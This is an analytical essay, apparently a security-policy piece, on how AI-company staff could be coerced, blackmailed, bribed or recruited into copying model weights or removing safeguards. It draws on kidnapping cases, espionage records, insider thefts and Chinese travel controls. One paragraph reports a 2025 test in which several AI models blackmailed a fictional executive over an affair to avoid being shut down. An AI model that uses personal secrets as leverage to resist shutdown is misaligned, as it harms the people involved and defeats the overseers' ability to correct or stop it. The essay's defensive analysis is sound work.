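In March 2026 attackers broke into a couple's home near Paris, used violence to make them transfer about €900,000 in bitcoin, and left. They had no reason to stay longer. A bitcoin transfer takes minutes, and people who hold their own coins have no bank that could stop, slow or reverse it, as the researcher Lukasz Olejnik points out in an analysis quoted by The Record.

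Copying a frontier model takes longer. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the weights take up 2 terabytes and the company lets no more than 10 megabytes a second leave its sensitive systems. The copy would take about 56 hours, and the gang would have to hold its hostages all that time while the administrator behaved normally and nobody looked into the unusual traffic.

Kidnappers can hold people for that long. The Malaysian gang held its victim for four days, and Italian gangs held some victims for months. The harder part would be keeping everyone else from noticing. A bank robber needs a coerced employee to seem calm for a day. The employee's colleagues also expect cash to leave the building, whereas nobody expects terabytes of model weights to leave an AI company, so monitoring has a better chance of catching the transfer if someone responds to the alarm.

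Changing what a model learns is slower still, because the employee would have to wait for a training run and keep colleagues from undoing the change. The longer a gang held the employee's family, the greater its risk of discovery. Threatening to come back later might be more practical, but it would give the employee weeks to ask for help.

It is also harder for kidnappers to identify someone who can copy a frontier model than someone who holds cryptocurrency. Gangs in Europe can find cryptocurrency holders by combining leaked customer records with other personal data and public transaction records. French authorities allege that one tax official sold confidential information about cryptocurrency investors to criminal networks. No public register lists the people who can copy a frontier model, though job titles may help an outsider guess. A thief would also have to find a buyer for a stolen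 model unless he wanted to use it himself, whereas stolen cryptocurrency is already money.

The comparison with wrench attacks on cryptocurrency holders works best for demands that one person can meet quickly, such as getting dangerous instructions out of a helpful-only model. If the company didn't monitor that person's requests, it might never learn about the crime. The comparison is weaker for theft of the model's weights.

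### Attacks and threats against AI companies

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old man from Texas of the attack. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and told security guards that he wanted to burn down the building and kill everyone inside. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), prosecutors also say he was carrying a document with the names and addresses of AI executives.

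Federal prosecutors allege that the man travelled to San Francisco to kill the company's chief executive, and charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), from the US Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. He also faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*, and a judge ordered him to stay in custody until his trial.

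His lawyer called the incident "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026) and later said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. In July, the state court scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial. At the end of October, the case was still described as a set of allegations, and the man had pleaded not guilty (Lin, *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*, 2026).

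Lin also lists several incidents at Anthropic during 2026:

- In April a man followed an employee into the lobby of the company's San Francisco office and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed". Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026) adds that he handed over an envelope and presented his message as a warning. The incident ended without force or an arrest.
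- That month, someone who had applied for a job under a false identity allegedly threatened online to harm employees' children. He framed this as punishment for the company stealing his work.
- In June a customer who wanted a refund wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol.
- In August a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the chief executive "in his sights". Anthropic reported the chat to the police and closed his account. He later said that he had been joking.

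Nothing in these accounts suggests that any of these people wanted command of an AI system. Some apparently attacked or threatened people out of anger, fear or mental illness, and one man said he was joking. The customer in June did make a demand, but only for his money back. If federal prosecutors are right, the April attack was meant to kill Altman, which would have left him unable to hand over a model.

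The incidents show that hostile strangers can find out where executives live and walk into a company's lobby, and a kidnapper would need to do similar things. Anthropic also told investors that it had experienced attempts to obtain confidential information "through physical or digital means". It didn't describe those attempts, but their aim is closer to what a coercer would want.

Liferaft, a company that monitors online threats for businesses, reported that digital threats against AI executives and data centres rose sevenfold between late February and May 2026. Il Post links the hostility to fears about jobs, the environment and social stability. Like CertiK, Liferaft has a commercial interest in such warnings. The sevenfold figure is also hard to interpret without the starting number, and not everyone who sends an angry message would carry out an attack. The rise is a good reason to protect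 staff, but it is weak evidence about the danger of kidnapping.

### Layers of protection

Security teams use *threat assessment* to judge which hostile people might attack. Concentrating on those who send threats can miss the most dangerous people. Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil's *Assassination in the United States* (1999) describes a US Secret Service study of 83 people who had attacked prominent figures in the United States or had approached them with a weapon to attack them. Fewer than one in ten had directly threatened the target or told the police of such a threat beforehand. Behaviour such as planning an attack or trying to get close to the target was a better guide.

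A kidnapper has even more reason than an assassin not to give warning, because he wants his target unguarded. He makes his threat once he has a hostage. Companies still have to investigate threatening messages, since some of the senders may be dangerous, but the absence of threats doesn't prove that employees are safe. The Secret Service studied attacks on public figures, so its data can't show how often kidnappers of less prominent employees give any warning.

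Protection at home has to work against people who try to talk their way in. CertiK notes that attackers pose as delivery workers, neighbours or police officers, and it recommends cameras, alarms and checks on visitors. These measures can discourage an attacker or give the police more time to arrive. They would do less against the friends and business partners who often appeared in Ordekian's interviews, because a victim may well invite them in.

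Travel takes a person away from those protections. Anthropic pays for cars with drivers, and its security programme requires some private flights. Companies can also check in advance that a meeting and the people attending it are genuine. Kidnappers in some of the cryptocurrency cases posed as investors and seized their victims at business meetings abroad.

Tiger kidnappers usually take family members hostage, so protecting only the executive would leave the likely hostages exposed. Anthropic's board decided in 2025 that the families of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, also needed enhanced protection. CertiK advises families to agree on emergency code words and to know whom to contact. Such measures are much harder to extend to every relative of every employee with sensitive access, and some relatives may not want them.

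Personal data deserves as much attention as locks and cameras. A company can limit who may look up employees' addresses, record each search, and avoid publishing which employees have access to the weights. Eight of the ten people whom Ordekian and colleagues interviewed recommended keeping a low profile. A systems administrator can follow that advice more easily than the chief executive of a famous company. For administrators, privacy may be the cheapest protection, and it can last until someone identifies them through a colleague or database.

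Insurance can cover some of the money that remains at risk. Roberts describes a policy from AnchorWatch, an American company that stores and insures bitcoin. Annual premiums for protection against wrench attacks start at 0.55 per cent of the insured coins' value, so insuring $10 million would cost at least $55,000 a year. The maximum payout is $100 million. Customers also have to let AnchorWatch take part in a system that requires several people to approve a transfer.

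The insurers' starting price of 0.55 per cent implies that they expect fewer than one total loss a year for every 180 fully insured customers, because otherwise they would expect to lose money. This rough estimate applies only to people who have adopted shared approval, and the market was very new when AnchorWatch set the price. Insurance against hacking cost about 3 to 4 per cent, which suggests that insurers worried more about hackers than about kidnappers.

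Insurance would do less for an AI company. A payment can replace stolen coins, but it can't retrieve a copied model or make someone forget dangerous instructions. The condition attached to AnchorWatch's policy would probably be more useful than the payment. An insurer could refuse to cover any AI company that let an employee acting alone copy the weights.

### What protection costs and whom it covers

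The most detailed figures for an AI company come from Anthropic's filings ahead of its planned initial public offering. Lin reports that the company spent $2.75 million protecting Dario Amodei in 2025, more than four times his base salary, and $1.29 million protecting Daniela Amodei. It spent another $97,055 on private flights for Dario Amodei. Anthropic didn't disclose its 2024 spending, so these figures don't show how quickly the costs have grown.

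Meta spent far more on its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In 2025 it spent about $22.5 million on security for him and his family, made up of about $8.5 million in direct costs and a $14 million allowance. Including aircraft, the total was $25.1 million. Il Post reports that nearly 40 per cent of leading technology companies declared spending on executive security in 2025, up from about 27 per cent four years earlier.

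These sums are small compared with the value of a frontier model, and protecting a chief executive makes sense even without the risk of coercion. But protecting many people this way would be expensive. Spending as much on each of 100 employees as on Daniela Amodei would cost $129 million a year. Most employees could manage with much less protection because they attract little public attention, but a company would still have to decide which of them to protect and how much.

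Guarding only the leaders can lead a criminal to target someone else. In the earlier made-up example, a criminal with a 30 per cent chance of a $100 million prize stood to gain $19 million on average after costs. Suppose that bodyguards cut his chance of success against the chief executive to 10 per cent and raise the cost of the attempt from $1 million to $5 million. His expected punishment still costs him $10 million, so he now expects to lose $5 million and leaves the chief executive alone. But if an unguarded administrator can deliver the same prize, the criminal still expects to gain $19 million by threatening that administrator.

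A state that fears no punishment would still expect to gain $5 million from attacking the guarded chief executive. It would expect to gain more from attacking the administrator, but it might prefer the chief executive if it wanted to influence the company's decisions rather than get a copy of its model.

CertiK advises cryptocurrency companies to ask whether any employee under duress could move assets, approve transactions, change permissions or expose customers' data. An AI company can ask whether any employee under duress could copy model weights or remove safeguards. The people who need protection may be quite different from those who appear in the news. There may also be fewer of them once the company has removed access that nobody needs.

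### What bodyguards leave open

Bodyguards can't do much about bribery or blackmail. An engineer can agree to a bribe or receive a threat of exposure over an ordinary phone, and may have good reasons to hide either from the security team. Pulejo and Querubín found more violence against Italian politicians who were harder to bribe. Conversely, a coercer might turn to bribery or blackmail when bodyguards make a target hard to kidnap.

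Guards can check that police officers are genuine, but they can't lawfully resist a valid arrest. Genuine officers may still be acting for criminals. In five of the cases that Ordekian and colleagues found in the news, corrupt officers took people to police stations and used false accusations to extort cryptocurrency from them. A company can send a lawyer and suspend the detained person's access, but bodyguards can't free that person. AnchorWatch's insurance doesn't cover seizure by a government.

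Protection also adds to the number of people a coercer might approach. Drivers, guards and assistants learn where an executive will be, and some of them spend time with the family. They need careful vetting and protection of their own, especially because they may earn far less than the executive.

Bodyguards' greatest limitation is that they look for danger from outside, while some of the people who could do the most harm are already allowed in the building. In October 2026 American authorities arrested an OpenAI employee over a hidden audio recorder at the company. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives the charge as using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. A guard at the entrance would have had no reason to turn away an employee. The case involves no allegation of violence,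 and an arrest is not proof of guilt.

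## Blackmail, bribery and recruitment of insiders

Capture usually happens through recruitment, much of which looks like friendship or business from the outside. A recruiter can take months or years, whereas a kidnapper has to finish before anyone notices that something is wrong. The recruited employee may keep coming to work, passing every entry check and carrying out one request after another.

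### How recruitment works

A recruiter first looks for someone who has access, or who knows someone who does. He then looks for something the person wants, such as money, a better job, admiration or revenge on a boss. He asks for a small favour that seems harmless and rewards it well. Once the person depends on the money or the friendship, he asks for more.

Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who gathered information for China, recruited two American officials. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department, describes how he met one of them, the retired air force officer James Fondren, through a country club. Fondren was trying to start a consulting business, and Kuo became his only client, paying $800 to $1,500 each for papers about Asia. In 2001 Fondren returned to government work, and Kuo's contact in China began to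 demand more sensitive material. Prosecutors later said that Fondren's 30 papers were thinly disguised versions of classified reports.

In 2006 Kuo met Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst who hoped to retire into a well-paid consulting job. Kuo said he was setting up such a firm and would need a partner. He paid for restaurants, trips and gambling in Las Vegas. He first asked for publicly available reports, and later for classified ones. Bergersen believed the information was going to Taiwan, which is friendly to the United States. Spies call this kind of deception a *false flag*. A recruiter could use it on an AI engineer by posing as an investor or a market researcher.

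Small favours help recruit insiders partly because people feel obliged to return them. Most people who accept a lunch buy one in return, though Herbig says this impulse doesn't automatically turn anyone into a spy. The early stages of recruitment are hard to police because they often break no rule. A company that wants to hear about them has to ask its staff to report contacts that seem harmless.

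### How a bribe becomes blackmail

A recruiter can only make offers until the employee accepts a first payment, which gives the recruiter proof of something that could end the employee's career or even send them to prison. The FBI secretly filmed Kuo tucking a bundle of cash into Bergersen's shirt pocket in exchange for a look at a classified report. Bergersen said he would go to jail if anyone found out, so Kuo hardly needed to threaten him, and Herbig mentions no threat.

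Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an engineer accepts $5,000 for explaining how her company's teams are organised. The recruiter then asks for the names of people who can copy the model's weights. If the company would dismiss her for taking the money, she would lose a job that pays $400,000 a year by confessing. She loses nothing that day by sending the names, but the recruiter then has proof of a worse offence, so his third request will be even harder to refuse.

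The company has some control over what happens to her if she confesses after the first payment. If she would only lose the $5,000 and have an unpleasant conversation, the recruiter has much less to threaten her with.

A blackmailer also takes a risk if he exposes an insider, because he would lose his source and might lead the police to himself. This protects her less if he works for a government that won't extradite him.

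Blackmail can also start with a private matter, such as an affair or an old offence, and the evidence can be fake. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), people already use AI to make blackmail material, though there is little systematic data on how often. Employees have less reason to obey a blackmailer if they expect the company to take them seriously when they say a video is fake.

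### What the records of spies show

MICE is a popular acronym for spies' motives: money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. It seems to come from Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB officer who defected to the United States in 1979 (Charney, 2014, *The Psychology of Espionage*). The list doesn't show how common each motive is.

Herbig's study examines the motives of 209 Americans who spied or tried to between 1947 and 2015. Most were convicted, but she also included people who fled, died or made a deal with prosecutors when the evidence against them was clear. The table groups them by when they began and gives each person one main motive. "Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States.

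| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 (44%) | 47 (63%) | 25 (37%) |
| Divided loyalties | 15 (22%) | 13 (18%) | 24 (35%) |
| Resentment, usually about work | 12 (17%) | 5 (7%) | 10 (15%) |
| Coercion | 5 (7%) | 0 | 0 |
| Pleasing someone, thrills or recognition | 6 (9%) | 9 (12%) | 8 (12%) |

Coercion was the main motive for only five people, all of whom began before 1980. It played some part for two people in each of the later groups. Herbig attributes the decline to the loss of two kinds of leverage. Communist governments could no longer threaten relatives trapped in Eastern Europe after the Iron Curtain fell, and a threat to reveal that someone was gay lost much of its force as Americans became more accepting. Neither change would protect an engineer who has a secret debt or whose parents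 live under a hostile government today.

The figures also cover only spies who were discovered, and coerced spies may be harder to catch. A bribed spy may leave bank transfers or live beyond his salary, while someone who obeys a blackmailer may do neither. If the authorities caught half of those who spied for money but only a tenth of those who were coerced, the 102 known spies in the table who acted mainly for money would represent 204 in total, and the five coerced ones would represent 50. Coerced spies would then make up about 20 per cent of the two groups combined, instead of the 5 per cent in the records.

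Nobody knows the real rates, and known cases could also overstate blackmail. Blackmail victims have a strong reason to seek help, and spies who are caught have a reason to say that somebody forced them. Chance also affects which spies are counted. The FBI arrested Ben-Ami Kadish in 2008 for passing American military documents to Israel between 1979 and 1985, so a count made a year earlier would have missed him.

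The low figure for coercion may also understate its role, because researchers coded the motives from public sources without interviewing the spies. Someone who started for money and continued out of fear would probably appear in the table under money. The records are therefore better evidence that threats rarely make people start spying than that threats rarely keep them spying.

Companies should probably watch for volunteers and for recruitment by family or friends, as well as for approaches by strangers. About 60 per cent of the most recent group volunteered. Of those who were recruited, about 40 per cent were recruited by family or friends. Money was the most common main motive, but 68 per cent of the group never received any, in some cases because the authorities stopped them first.

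### Three attempts to buy insiders

Ahmad Abouammo handled Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East. In June 2014, during an office tour he had arranged for Saudi entrepreneurs, he met Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, who is now Saudi Arabia's crown prince. At first, Binasaker asked for help with verifying the prince's account and dealing with an impostor, which were normal requests for someone in Abouammo's job.

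According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Abouammo* (2024), Binasaker gave Abouammo a luxury watch that December, and they discussed an anonymous critic of the royal family. Abouammo then repeatedly looked up the critic's private contact details. Binasaker sent $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father, and another $200,000 after Abouammo left Twitter.

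Abouammo later advertised the watch for $42,000. Twitter required employees to report gifts from people who had business with the company, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*. If Abouammo didn't report the watch, Binasaker could have threatened to expose him even before paying him any money. Abouammo told the FBI that "mounting pressure" from Saudi contacts was one reason he left Twitter. He had strong reason to present himself as a victim, and he kept taking Binasaker's money, but his account is consistent with favours turning into pressure.

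A jury convicted the former Twitter employee on six counts in 2022, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and acquitted him on five others. The appeals court upheld the convictions but ordered a new sentence. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for falsifying a document because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong place. The ruling left the other five convictions in place, according to Internazionale's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* (2026).

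Abouammo had also introduced Saudi officials to Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer. In one day in June 2015, Alzabarah allegedly opened the private data of about 5,502 users (Claims Journal, 2020). Twitter didn't confront him until December, reportedly after Western officials warned the company (Engadget, 2018). Twitter took his laptop and escorted him out of the building (SecureWorld), but he left the country the next day. Prosecutors charged him in 2019, when they believed he was in Saudi Arabia (US Department of Justice, *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*, 2019).

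Twitter's systems had recorded which accounts Abouammo opened, and prosecutors later used those records in court. But such records can't prevent harm until someone reads them, and an alert after Alzabarah's first hundred look-ups might have stopped him that day. His escape also suggests that a company should talk to the police before it confronts a suspect.

Monitoring worked better at Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, but still too late to prevent a theft. In May 2025 the company disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support agents to copy customer data and were demanding $20 million not to reveal it. Coinbase refused, and paying would not have guaranteed that the criminals deleted the data. It offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest. Coinbase said that it had already caught agents opening records without a business reason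 and had dismissed them. By then the criminals had the data of about 69,000 customers, which they could use to pose as Coinbase staff and trick people into handing over their cryptocurrency.

In the summer of 2020 a Russian visitor offered a Russian-speaking Tesla employee in Nevada $1 million to plant malicious software in the company's network. The visitor's associates planned to steal data and demand a ransom for it. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI, and he then helped agents record further meetings. They arrested the visitor that August, before the plot did any damage. He pleaded guilty in 2021, and the judge sentenced him to time served.

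The Tesla employee had an easier decision than Abouammo in one respect, because the request was plainly criminal and he had done nothing wrong that he would have to confess when reporting it. Abouammo had begun with ordinary requests from an important customer. To report the first clearly improper one, he would have had to explain the watch, and a few weeks later the look-ups and the $100,000 as well. The Coinbase agents were far from headquarters, presumably earned much less than either man, and may not have known whom to tell.

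Three cases can't prove what makes people report. The Tesla case is public only because the employee spoke up, and other people may refuse bribes without telling anyone. But the comparison suggests companies should make reporting easy before the first mistake, and still possible after it.

### Insiders at AI laboratories

In the clearest case at an AI developer, a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of trade secrets for China's benefit, including designs for custom hardware and software for training advanced AI, as Gekker and colleagues note in their July 2026 agenda. They also describe North Koreans who became insiders at American companies by using stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get remote IT jobs. No court has yet tested the accusation against the OpenAI employee arrested in October 2026 over a hidden recorder.

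None of these accounts describes blackmail or threats. That is mildly reassuring, but there are very few cases, and successful blackmail would leave little to report. Delaney and colleagues warn that even excellent personnel security can't rule out foreign agents, who are hard to catch.

### Vetting and its limits

Commercial background checks miss exposure to blackmail and coercion because they mostly look at criminal records and past jobs, not at gambling debts or friendships with foreign intelligence officers. Gekker and colleagues suggest borrowing from government security clearances, which also examine finances, foreign contacts, drug use and sometimes mental health treatment. A company could use parts of that process without requiring a formal clearance. The experts consulted for the agenda ranked the idea tenth for cost-effectiveness but did not include it in their top ten for importance.

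Government clearances don't catch everyone either. When Fondren regained his Top Secret clearance in 2001, he had been paid to write papers for Kuo's contact for about four years and had travelled to China to meet him. Bergersen also held a Top Secret clearance. *I'm Sorry Dave* points out that insider risk changes over time, sometimes quickly, while vetting happens before an organisation decides to trust someone. A person can pass every check and then get divorced, fall into debt or meet a recruiter. Gekker and colleagues therefore propose repeating the checks periodically and whenever someone gains more access.

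Wider vetting would also flag many people who would never give in. Suppose that five of a company's 1,000 employees would give in to a recruiter, and that a check flags 80 per cent of them and 5 per cent of everyone else. The check would flag about 54 people, only four of whom would give in. Dismissing all 54 would be unjust, and the company would lose 50 trustworthy employees. The company would do better to limit the check to people with sensitive access and to treat a warning sign as a reason to offer help.

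Most of the people harmed by mistakes would probably be foreign staff and immigrants. Naturalised citizens made up 23 of the 67 Americans in Herbig's most recent group, well above their share of the population, so foreign ties seem to matter. But the other 44 were American from birth. Divided loyalties played at least some part for 30 of the 67, and 13 of those 30 were American-born. The study covers only American citizens, so it can't show whether foreign employees are riskier.

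A blanket rule against foreign ties could also have excluded the Tesla employee who reported the bribe. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict security drives away talented people and slows research. It would be fairer to ask everyone in a sensitive role the same questions, including whether anyone could put pressure on their relatives, and to use the answers to plan protection.

### Financial help and early disclosure

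Some people start spying because they need money quickly. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who became one of the best-paid American spies in Herbig's study, began spying because he wanted $50,000 to pay his debts. An AI company could easily afford a confidential loan of that size. But Ames later said the money also mattered because it showed he wasn't a failure, and an emergency fund can't do much about that. Financial help is probably most useful for people with an urgent debt, including contractors, who may earn far less than the engineers they work with.

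A promise not to punish early disclosure would address blackmail more directly. An employee could report a suspicious friendship, an unreported gift or a first small favour and keep their job. The company might have to suspend the employee's access while it investigated, but it could keep paying them and not treat the suspension as a penalty. This promise would matter especially to foreign employees whose right to stay in the country depends on their job.

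A company's promise to protect insiders who come forward needs limits, or someone could take bribes for a year and confess only when an investigator came close. Protection could be complete for people who report an approach, generous for those who report a first mistake soon afterwards, and unavailable to anyone who has knowingly handed over model weights for money. Someone who acted under a threat of violence needs separate treatment, since punishing victims would discourage others from reporting. A company also can't promise that prosecutors will be lenient, so it should offer to pay for an independent lawyer.

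Employees must know about the promise and believe it. Delaney and colleagues recommend that AI developers tell regulators whether they train staff to recognise coercion, and whether people who think they are targets can report it confidentially. A company could also publish how many reports it receives and how many of the employees who made them kept their jobs, as long as the numbers are large enough that no one can be identified.

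### Monitoring and the secrets it collects

Monitoring can catch people who never come forward, as it did at Coinbase. But thorough monitoring and vetting also produce files on employees' debts, relationships and medical treatment, which would be very useful to a blackmailer. A French tax official has been accused of selling cryptocurrency investors' details to criminals, and an insider with access to employee files could misuse them in a similar way. The people who keep these files therefore become targets for recruitment too.

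The risk is smaller if a company monitors what employees do with sensitive systems and leaves their private lives alone. For example, it can detect unusual copying of model weights without knowing whether an employee is having an affair. Where vetting does have to cover private matters, an outside body could hold the details and tell the company only whether the person may have access and what support they need. That body should also delete details it no longer needs and record every search.

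AI systems that read employees' messages might misuse what they find. In June 2025 Anthropic published a test that gave each of 16 models access to a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown. Anthropic later reported that none of its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 (released in October 2025) onwards blackmailed the executive in this test. Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. These later results are therefore weaker evidence of how the models would handle real secrets.

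Chief executives need a different arrangement, because the security staff who would normally receive a report work for them. A blackmailed chief executive might fear losing authority by telling those staff, and staff who suspected blackmail might fear for their jobs. The board could appoint an outside lawyer to take reports from or about the chief executive, and agree in advance that the executive could temporarily step back from sensitive decisions without resigning.

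## Pressure from governments

A chief executive who receives a blackmail threat can go to the police, but if the pressure comes from a government, the police may be the ones applying it. Most defences against criminals rely on the coercer breaking the law and having to hide, but a government may be acting legally and have no need to hide.

### What a government can do that a criminal can't

A government can detain people lawfully, and bodyguards can do nothing to prevent it. The authorities look for a hostage taken by a gang, but when they are holding the person themselves, the family and the company can do little more than hire a lawyer and complain in public.

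A government can also forbid people to speak about an order it has given them. An engineer threatened by a gang may be too frightened to warn anyone, but she is legally free to do so, whereas under a secrecy order, warning a colleague could itself be an offence. Companies rely on honest employees to raise the alarm, and a secrecy order gives those employees a legal reason to keep quiet.

A government can reach everyone in its territory at once. The gang that robbed the Northern Bank needed enough members to control two households, whereas a government could summon ten employees to ten different offices on the same morning. Requiring several people to approve an action therefore gives little protection against a government that all of them live under, which is one argument for having approvers live in different countries.

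A government can also keep up the pressure for years. If an employee under pressure had, say, a 5 per cent chance of giving in each month, a gang that could keep going for one month would have a 5 per cent chance of success, while a government that kept going for three years would have an 84 per cent chance. Real people are less predictable, since some would never give in and others would find a way to leave, but pressure is generally more likely to succeed the longer it lasts.

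Governments have reasons for restraint that gangs lack. They may want a company to stay and pay taxes, their own courts may rule against them, and other countries may retaliate. Most of their demands on AI companies are ordinary regulation, which the companies ought to obey. A company that treated every official demand as coercion would place itself above the law.

### The Manus founders

Manus makes AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for users. The company announced in July 2025 that it had moved its office from Beijing to Singapore, and Meta announced in December that it was buying Manus (Fortune, 2026). Chinese authorities said they would review the deal, pointing out that Manus still relied on Chinese staff and technology.

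In March 2026 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Both were founders of the company and were based in Singapore. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) reports that officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them they couldn't leave the country. The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* adds that they could still travel within China and that Meta maintained its $2 billion purchase of Manus was lawful. On 26 March a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said they knew nothing about a ban.

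In April regulators ordered Meta to undo the purchase. By mid-August they had told Manus that its business would not suffer after it separated from Meta, and China was planning to let the founders travel again, according to Now Finance's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*. Manus became independent on 1 September, with its founders back in charge. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reports that earlier shareholders, including the technology company Tencent, had bought it back from Meta for $2 billion.

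The authorities have since lifted the exit ban on Xiao, as Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reported on 8 October. The ban had lasted between five and seven months. Ji is leading the company again too, but it's less clear whether he can leave China.

The ban looks like leverage because the founders stayed in China until Meta agreed to give up the company. It may also have been a precaution, since investigators in many countries try to keep people within reach until an inquiry is over, and Fortune notes that Beijing routinely does this. Both explanations could be true, because officials can start using a precautionary ban as leverage once they notice that somebody wants it lifted.

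There are no reports that officials asked the founders to hand over or alter an AI system. Their demand was about who would own the company, and the founders couldn't meet it alone because they had already sold it. The case is still a warning to AI companies that hope to escape a government by moving abroad, since Manus's founders came back when Beijing summoned them even though the company had moved its office.

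### Travel approval for AI staff

The two Manus founders barred from leaving China were under investigation, but China also restricts travel by AI staff who have not been accused of wrongdoing.

The restrictions began as advice in early 2025, when officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province warned leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The officials reportedly feared that these experts might reveal how far Chinese technology had advanced, and that the United States might detain some of them and use them as leverage in negotiations.

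That March, staff at DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, began handing in their passports. By May 2026 the controls had spread to more private companies, including Alibaba. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reports that people doing advanced AI work that the government considered strategically important now needed official approval to travel abroad. The rules covered some founders, researchers and executives, but it was unclear how officials chose them. China had controlled the travel of academics, public employees and executives of state-owned companies for years, but extending the controls to private companies was new.

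It was not always clear whether employers or the government had made the rules, so an engineer who wanted to object would first have to find out which. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that engineers hand their passports to their employers, who sometimes present this as company policy and sometimes as government guidance. MLex's *China tightens exit controls on top AI talent amid US tech rivalry* (2026) attributes the measures to the Ministry of Public Security's exit and entry administration.

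In late September, China's government extended its travel curbs to the spouses and children of people whose work it considers vital to state security, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). This gives the authorities more leverage, whether or not that was the aim. If an engineer is allowed to attend a conference abroad but his wife and children have to stay in China, he has a strong reason to return and to avoid upsetting officials while he is away.

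These controls are reportedly meant to protect technology and trade secrets, and China has some grounds for concern. Recruiters approach engineers, and another government can detain people more easily when they are abroad. A travel rule may protect an engineer from foreign coercion, but it also makes the engineer depend more on the goodwill of officials at home. There is no public evidence that those officials have used this power to make anyone misuse a model.

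The controls may also drive away the people they are meant to keep. Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, said that for retaining talent "carrots are more important than sticks". Someone choosing where to begin a career in AI may prefer a country that won't keep their passport.

### China's new exit rules

A national regulation on leaving and entering China took effect on 15 September 2026. Its stated aims include protecting travellers' lawful rights and safeguarding national sovereignty, security and development interests, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) provides an English translation. Two of the regulation's 19 articles matter most to people who work on AI.

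Article 4 lets government departments stop a citizen from leaving the country if the person has violated export-control, technology-transfer or other regulations in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. No court has to approve the decision. The article's other exit bans last from six months to three years, but this one has no stated limit.

Under Article 6, the department has to give the person written reasons, the legal basis for the ban and an explanation of how to challenge it. It may withhold all of this if telling the person could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Technology cases are quite likely to involve national security, so the exception could apply to many of the people Article 4 covers. It is hard to appeal a ban without knowing the reasons for it or where to send the appeal.

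Readers of the regulation disagree about how far it goes. In *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), an article in the Communist Party-owned newspaper Global Times, a professor at China People's Police University said a ban requires both a violation and a possible danger to security. China's immigration agency denied in the same article that the rules restrict ordinary travel. *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), an analysis by the Japanese export-control organisation CISTEC, concludes that the rules give a clear legal basis for bans like the one on Manus, even where no specific export rule has been violated. The wording of Article 4 fits the professor's reading better because it requires a violation, though "other regulations" could mean a great many things.

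The Global Times article also points out that other countries restrict travel for security reasons. The American government can refuse a passport if it decides that the applicant's activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy, and Australia has a similar power. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks only China does this, but it doesn't address the complaint about secret reasons or justify restrictions on a spouse or child who has done nothing.

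Critics such as Sasha Chhabra, a security analyst in Taiwan, think the regulation mainly makes existing practice look more lawful (Radio Free Asia, *New rules to protect tech secrets could strand Taiwanese visitors in China*, 2026). Taiwan has warned its technology workers about visiting China, because Beijing regards them as Chinese citizens and the rules therefore apply to them. Beijing says they have no reason to worry.

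Publishing a rule is better than enforcing an unwritten one, because people can read it and argue about what it means. But this regulation doesn't explain the travel approval system, under which an AI researcher who has violated no regulation can still need approval for a holiday abroad. The lawyers 宋 and 管 (2026) point out in *841 号令深度解读* that the regulation creates no general requirement to get permission before leaving the country.

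### Threats against local staff

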